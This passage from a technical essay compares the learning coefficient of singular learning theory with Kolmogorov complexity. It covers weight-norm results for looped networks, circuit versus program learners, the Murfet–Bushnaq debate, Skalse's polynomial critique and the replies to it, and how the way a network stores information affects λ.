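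The zeros in the table matter as much as the other entries, because changing one would change the program. They add nothing to the norm but restrict the volume of good weights, so a small norm does not imply a small B or a small λ. When each weight can take only finitely many values, λ is not defined.

For networks without loops, circuit size takes the place of program length. According to Musat, Arthur Jacot proved in 2025 that the smallest weight norm of a residual network approximating a function and the size of a binary circuit for that function bound each other. This result has the same form as Bushnaq's conjecture but uses a different measure of complexity.

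Musat's paper also gives a partial negative result on priors. Musat considers looped networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. So even where the smallest norm tracks program length, random weights need not reproduce Solomonoff's prior. This does not refute Bushnaq's second conjecture, which concerns a network of fixed size. Musat also leaves open whether a distribution with an unlimited expected number of nonzero weights could still give a reasonable prior over programs.

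Training can fail to find a short program even when one exists. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* constructs a training objective for transformers that favours a simple, well-generalizing solution to an algorithmic task, but standard optimizers did not find that solution from random initial weights.

### Learning with machines and with circuits

The choice between programs and circuits matters more when the two lengths can differ more. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares two learners that follow the MDL principle. One picks the shortest Turing machine program that fits the examples, and the other picks the shortest Boolean circuit. The results for circuits also hold for finite-precision networks that never reuse a weight. The comparison covers the number of examples each learner needs, not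 the computation required to find the shortest hypothesis.

A circuit learner has little advantage over a program learner. A program can contain a circuit's description and a fixed interpreter for it, so a guarantee for the circuit learner also holds for the program learner, with at most a constant factor more examples.

In the other direction, the circuit learner may need more examples by a factor that grows at least like 2^k / k for functions of k input bits. The proof uses a short program that searches through all functions of k bits until it finds one that no small circuit approximates. This search takes impractically long, so Pinon and colleagues also consider programs whose running time is at most a fixed power of k.

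Their example is the parity of all k bits, unlike the earlier parity problem, in which the relevant subset was secret. One short program computes parity for inputs of every length, so the number of examples the program learner needs does not grow with k. A circuit needs at least k − 1 two-input gates to depend on every bit. If there are far fewer than k examples, some circuit with fewer gates than that fits them all, and the circuit learner chooses it. That circuit ignores at least one bit, and flipping that bit always changes the correct answer, so the circuit is right on exactly half of all inputs. The number of examples the circuit learner needs therefore grows at least nearly in proportion to k.

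A machine that runs for t steps can be converted into a circuit whose size is at most proportional to the machine's number of rules times t log t. For 10,000 steps, t log₂ t is about 133,000, while Levin's measure, Kt, adds only log₂ t, or 13.3 bits, to the program's length. If λ does follow circuit size in feedforward networks, it can grow far more with running time than Kt does.

Nobody knows whether the gap for efficient programs can grow faster than linearly in k. Pinon and colleagues prove that if it cannot, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. The gap does grow faster if some function computable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, an assumption complexity theorists already use to remove randomness from algorithms. A proof of faster growth from the standard MDL guarantee would show that some problem solvable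 in polynomial time needs circuits that grow faster than linearly, and nobody has proved such a lower bound even for the larger class NP.

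## Where the analogy with Kolmogorov complexity fails

The length of a program or circuit doesn't depend on how many observations a learner has seen, whereas the penalty λ log n grows with the number of observations n. When Murfet and Bushnaq discussed the February 2025 sketch online, Murfet based his main objection on this difference.

### A constant against a rate

Suppose the hypotheses form a countable list, as programs do. By the theorem on mixtures that Sterkenburg accepts, a learner with prior weights of 2^(−K) loses at most K bits more than a hypothesis of complexity K, however many observations it has seen. Murfet points out that the theorem also holds for any other weights, so K appears in the bound only if someone chooses weights that depend on K.

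In a continuous model, the extra loss grows like λ log n, and the prior density affects only the constant term. Building K into the prior therefore changes only that constant, which the log n term eventually outgrows. In a regular model, the coefficient of log n is d/2 whatever the true distribution is, so one can still argue that only the constant separates simple true distributions from complicated ones. In a singular model, λ also differs between them. Murfet sees no clear reason to care more about the constant than about the leading term. He concludes that K is central to Solomonoff induction only because the hypotheses there are countable.

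Computers store weights with finite precision, so the possible settings of any real network are countable too. Murfet answers that the posterior behaves as if the weights were continuous until there are enough data to distinguish neighbouring floating-point numbers. He compares this to describing sound in a solid by differential equations, although the solid consists of atoms. For a single weight with excess loss w², n observations determine w to within about 1/√n. Distinguishing stored values 2⁻⁸ apart therefore takes about 65,000 observations, and distinguishing values 2⁻¹⁶ apart takes about 4.3 billion. Once the data are sufficient to distinguish neighbouring values, the penalty for this weight stops growing.

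Bushnaq replied that K is not in the constant term if the network simulates a universal machine. In his construction, K is multiplied by the number of bits per weight, or by about ½ log n if the weights are real numbers. Even if each program bit fixed only one weight, which is more favourable than his construction, a 1,000-bit program would give λ ≤ 500, and the leading term at a million observations could be as large as 10,000 bits. A learner whose hypotheses are programs needs at most 1,000 bits for the same program.

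Murfet answered that this still gives only an upper bound on λ, as Theorem 4.1 does for noisy codes, and Bushnaq agreed that his description of λ as "sort of" K was misleading. The error-correcting programs and the walking and switching machines rule out an exact match between λ and K.

K and λ look more similar if we ask how soon the predictions become good. With K = 1,000, the program learner's total expected excess loss is at most 693 nats, so the excess can be above 0.01 nats on at most 69,300 observations. With λ = 500, a Bayesian network learner's expected excess loss is about λ/n, which falls below 0.01 nats after 50,000 observations. The totals still differ in order because the network learner's small excess losses keep adding up without limit, while the program learner's total never exceeds 693 nats.

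### How much data the leading term needs

Murfet's argument shows which term wins in the end, but the end may be far away. Suppose two regions of parameter space fit the data equally well. Region A has λ = 10 and a constant of 500 bits, and region B has λ = 20 and a constant of 100 bits. Their code lengths, beyond the shared cost of the data, are:

| Observations | Region A: 10 log₂ n + 500 | Region B: 20 log₂ n + 100 |
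|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 600 | 300 |
| 2²⁰ | 700 | 500 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 900 | 900 |
| 2⁶⁰ | 1,100 | 1,300 |

Region A has half the coefficient of region B, but its code is shorter only beyond 2⁴⁰ observations (about 1.1 trillion). At 2²⁰ observations (about a million), the posterior favours region B by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. Predicting the region with the lower λ would be wrong here, because the difference in the constant term outweighs the difference in the λ term. For a program learner, K is also part of the constant term.

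Constants can be much larger than this in a neural network. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that, with finite data, the errors of the asymptotic approximation may be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The post also notes that Watanabe's formula requires the degeneracy to be exact in the limit of infinite data. A network's degeneracy may be only approximate, for instance because the network replaces a continuous Fourier transform with a discrete one.

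A model with a single weight w and excess loss G = w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w² shows the effect. λ is exactly 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates near w = 0, but it does so only when |w| is below 0.001, where the excess loss is about 10⁻¹² or less. Until there are about 10¹² observations, each doubling of the data adds a quarter of a bit to the penalty, as if λ were 1/4. An experimenter with a million observations would measure 1/4, and 1/4 is the better number for predicting the learner's behaviour at that scale.

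### An arbitrary constant that looks simple

A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse leaves λ unchanged, because it multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor. Replacing w by w⁵ is smooth, but its inverse is infinitely steep at zero, and the coefficient changes there. The same happens in the cubic model of a slope at slope 0, which most people would call a simple slope anyway. A similar change of variables can also lower the coefficient of a function that nobody would call simple.

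Suppose each observation in a model has a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean c + w⁵, where the weight w ranges from −1 to 1 and c is a constant built into the model. If the true mean is c, the excess loss is w¹⁰/2, so λ = 1/10. If the true mean is any other number the model can produce, w⁵ is approximately linear in w near the correct weight, so the excess loss is approximately quadratic there and λ = 1/2.

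Nothing in this calculation depends on what c is. Let c be a binary fraction near 0.6 whose remaining digits, about 1,000 of them, come from coin tosses. Its shortest program is then almost certainly about 1,000 bits long. A mean of zero, which the model can also produce, has a very short program. The last two columns give the number of bits needed to single out the good weights, calculated from the share of the range they fill:

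| True mean | K in bits | λ | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Bits at ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | about 1,000 | 1/10 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 0 | a few | 1/2 | 11.2 | 21.2 |

The two measures rank the means in opposite orders. The model already contains c, so a complete description should also count 1,000 bits for the model. These bits are needed whichever mean is correct, so they raise both rows equally and don't change the order of the bit counts.

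A better objection is that a universal machine can also be chosen to give c a low complexity. We can modify any universal machine so that the one-bit program 1 prints c, while a program that starts with 0 runs the rest as before. On the new machine c has complexity 1, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. Kolmogorov complexity therefore also depends on an arbitrary choice, that of the machine, and Sterkenburg and others have criticized Solomonoff induction on related grounds.

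The doctored machine, however, saves about 1,000 bits on c regardless of how much data there is. The model saves 0.4 log₂ n bits on c to leading order, which grows without limit but slowly, reaching 8 bits at a million observations and 1,000 bits only at 2^2,500. For any data set that anyone could collect, the doctored machine is the more biased of the two. But the model has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. Two parameterizations of the same family of distributions can give description lengths for a single distribution that differ by more than any constant, and the ratio of their coefficients can also exceed any constant. With w¹⁰¹ in place of w⁵, the coefficient at c falls to 1/202.

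### Skalse's polynomial

Real architectures are not designed around a secret constant, so the example does not settle whether they give low coefficients to simple functions. A dispute over this question began in November 2023 with Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse asks why networks with more parameters than training examples generalize well, even though they could also fit random labels, and denies that singular learning theory answers the question.

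Skalse's main example is a learner with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the only data point has input 1 and output 1. The functions that fit it include 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴. Skalse considers the constant function f(x) = 1 the simplest and therefore the best guess. But he says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around the constant function. The learner is then biased towards complicated functions and should be expected to generalize worse than a learner without redundant parameters. He adds that the same happens with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

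The exact learning coefficients do not support this ranking. With training data only at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the polynomial's five coefficients. This sum always changes when θ₁ does, so the perfect settings form a smooth surface, and λ is 1/2 at all five solutions. If the inputs vary enough to determine every coefficient, each coefficient contributes 1/2, and λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴, 10 for x³, 9 for x², 8 for x and 7 for the constant function, so x⁴ has an advantage only in the log log n term.

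Skalse's conclusion that the learner is biased towards x⁴ still holds, but for a different reason. Suppose the parameters are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. The constant term is a product of five parameters, which lies within 0.01 of zero about 9.6 percent of the time but within 0.01 of one only about 0.19 percent of the time. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, which lies that close to either value 0.5 percent of the time. The coefficients of x, x² and x³ are zero for both functions, so random parameters come this close to x⁴ about 50 times as often as to the constant function. Both functions fit the training example, so training on it does not change this ratio.

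Skalse argues from this example that singular learning theory cannot explain generalization. What a Bayesian learner predicts from little data depends on its prior over parameters and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting, and the theory abstracts away from both. He calls its theorem that the expected loss becomes low "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the theorem guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own prior, which may not suit the problems people care about.

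### The replies to Skalse

Murfet accepted that one can build a learner in which a simple function has a higher LLC than a complicated one, though he was unsure which solution in the polynomial example had the lower coefficient. In his reply, he described K as the number of bits needed to write a machine on the description tape of a universal machine, which is a kind of absolute measure. He described the LLC as measuring the bits needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right, which is relative to a model. He thinks the two are related but not the same, because K involves no search. Skalse agreed and said his example was meant to show this.

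Murfet then split the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalize at all, when criteria such as the BIC seem to rule it out. He thinks singular learning theory nearly answers this, if one sets aside doubts about the limit of infinite data, the difference between the posterior and SGD, and Watanabe's condition on the variance of the log ratio. The second is why neural networks, among all singular models, generalize well on natural data. He conceded that the theory offers no deep reason for this, since nobody knows what distinguishes networks from other singular models or what makes data natural. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and that he had never found the first question very mysterious.

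The theory does restate the second part in a useful form, according to Murfet. Draw one parameter at random from the posterior. Its expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-probabilities of the data vary across the posterior. Asking why networks generalize then means asking why L₀, λ and ν are low on natural data. Skalse granted that this reduction is not trivial, but he expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

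His own explanation is that random parameters produce a function of complexity K with a probability of roughly 2^(−K), and that SGD is roughly like drawing at random from the parameters that fit the data. He says the explanation from singular learning theory works only if one also assumes that the parameter-function map favours simple functions and that a low λ usually goes with low complexity. He believes both assumptions, but thinks they make the theory unnecessary. The parity problem shows that SGD cannot resemble such a random draw on every task.

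*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* argues instead that Skalse's explanation can count as part of singular learning theory, because it is a theory of how singular models learn, and suggests investigating whether it gives bounds on λ. The volume law supports this view. The probability that random parameters produce a function to within a tolerance ε is the relative volume V(ε), and −log V(ε) is λ log(1/ε) plus a constant, ignoring the multiplicity. Skalse's explanation concerns the value of −log V(ε) at a realistic tolerance, while Watanabe's theorem gives the rate at which the same quantity grows as ε shrinks.

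Liam Carroll, whose introduction to the theory was one of the texts Skalse criticized, called the polynomial example pathological and suspected that λ and K are reasonably correlated in practice. He cited a small network in which the posterior put more weight on a solution with one active unit than on a solution with two. In the comments under Carroll's post, Skalse agreed that the example is pathological and wrote that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this correlation is an additional assumption about networks and does not follow from the mathematics. Neither of them offered a measurement of the correlation. K cannot be computed, so any test would have to use a substitute such as compressed file size.

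### Many bits in one weight

Even if simple functions tend to have low coefficients, a low coefficient need not mean a simple function, because λ does not register how much information a single weight holds. Suppose a recurrent network doubles a stored number at every step and bases its predictions on the result. After k steps, a small error in the stored number has grown by a factor of 2^k. If w is the deviation from the correct value, the excess loss is

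G = 4^k w².

For w between −1 and 1, the good weights at tolerance ε fill a fraction 2^(−k)√ε of the range, so singling them out takes k + ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. The weight must be correct to k more binary digits than in the ordinary case G = w², and those digits could encode a k-bit program. Yet λ, the coefficient of log₂(1/ε), is 1/2 for every k, because the k extra bits are all in the constant term.

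How a network stores information therefore affects λ more than how much it stores. The table compares three ways of storing 100 incompressible bits. The total is the free energy at a million observations, without the losses under the best parameter, for a uniform prior and no sampling noise:

| Storage | λ | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The signs of 100 weights, whose sizes have no effect | 0 | 100 |
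| The digits of one weight | 1/2 | 110 |
| 100 weights that must each be exactly ½ or −½ | 50 | 1,014 |

The Kolmogorov complexity K is about 100 bits in all three cases. The first method needs a sharp threshold between positive and negative weights, so the loss is not analytic and Watanabe's theorem does not apply. We can still calculate the volume. In the third method, the learner must specify about ten binary digits of each weight, although only one of those digits carries information.

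A Bayesian learner would much prefer the second method to the third, but gradient descent would probably not find the second. On the loss 4^k w², gradient descent is unstable unless the step size is below 4^(−k), which for k = 20 is about 10⁻¹². Floating-point formats also limit how many digits a weight can hold.

Musat's theorem links the smallest weight norm of a looped network to K / log₂ K. It assumes fixed precision, so each weight holds only a bounded number of bits, which rules out this kind of storage. One reason Musat gives for this assumption is that real-valued weights can hold infinite information, which makes networks more powerful than Turing machines.

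At fixed precision, K regains the role it has for programs. Let N be a network's weight norm as Musat measures it. If the network halts on every input and fits n independent training examples perfectly, then with high probability its error rate on new examples is below

(N log₂ N + terms of order N) / n.

The numerator does not grow with n, unlike λ log n. Musat also considers training with a penalty on the norm. If the penalty for each unit of N adds about as many bits as the logarithm of the total code length, the best network compresses the training data asymptotically as well as the best hypothesis under a prior of 2^(−K).

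These results concern the network with the smallest norm or the lowest penalized loss, while λ concerns volume, or how many networks do equally well. Musat finds that the correspondence with K does not extend easily to volume. Prior weights of β^(−N), where β is a fixed base and N is a function's smallest norm, would be a natural choice, but they cannot be scaled to add up to one. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of about K, and each would get a weight of about β^(−K / log₂ K), so their total weight grows without limit as K increases, whatever β is.

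### Inputs that never occur

K describes a function on all its inputs. λ depends only on the parameter space and the excess loss G, which is an average over the inputs that occur in the data, so the same function can have a different λ when those inputs change. In Skalse's polynomial example, x⁴ has λ = 1/2 if every input is 1, and λ = 5/2 if the inputs vary enough to determine all the coefficients.

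Suppose part of a network is active only on 1,000 special inputs and stores an arbitrary yes-or-no answer to each. If the answers look random, they add about 1,000 bits to K. If the special inputs never occur in the data and the weights in that part affect no other prediction, the loss is flat in those weights and they add nothing to λ. Networks that differ only in these answers therefore have the same λ, even if one of them gives the same answer to all 1,000 inputs.

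Rare inputs behave differently from absent ones. Let a model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, and suppose the correct prediction is always zero. If x₁ has average square 1 and is zero whenever x₂ is 1, then up to a constant factor

G = w₁² + q w₂².

When q = 0, this is the strip and λ = 1/2, but λ jumps to 1 for any positive q, however small. The free energy changes continuously with q. For q = 10⁻⁹ and a million observations, the second weight adds practically nothing to the code length, because x₂ has almost certainly never been 1. At 10¹² observations, x₂ has been 1 about a thousand times, and the second weight adds about 5 bits. A behaviour thus contributes to λ if its inputs can occur at all, but it adds noticeably to the code length only once they have occurred often enough.

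Part of the contrast disappears if K measures the shortest program that gives correct answers on the inputs that can occur, rather than the shortest program for the whole function. This is the complexity in Theorem 4.1, and like λ it does not depend on the function's values at other inputs. But a program that fits the data still gives a definite answer on those inputs, and a learner that weights programs by length favours simple answers there. In the model with two weights and q = 0, the Bayesian learner ends up with w₂ spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the prior. If x₂ is then 1 for the first time, the learner's possible predictions are spread just as widely. The coefficient of 1/2 does not reflect this spread, because the unused weight does not enter it.

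Bushnaq attributes the difference to the error used to define the volume behind λ, which is averaged over the training distribution and measured against the true labels. The quantity B in his bound for shifted inputs uses neither this average nor the true labels, so it would count the 1,000 stored answers, but using it requires specifying in advance which inputs are possible.
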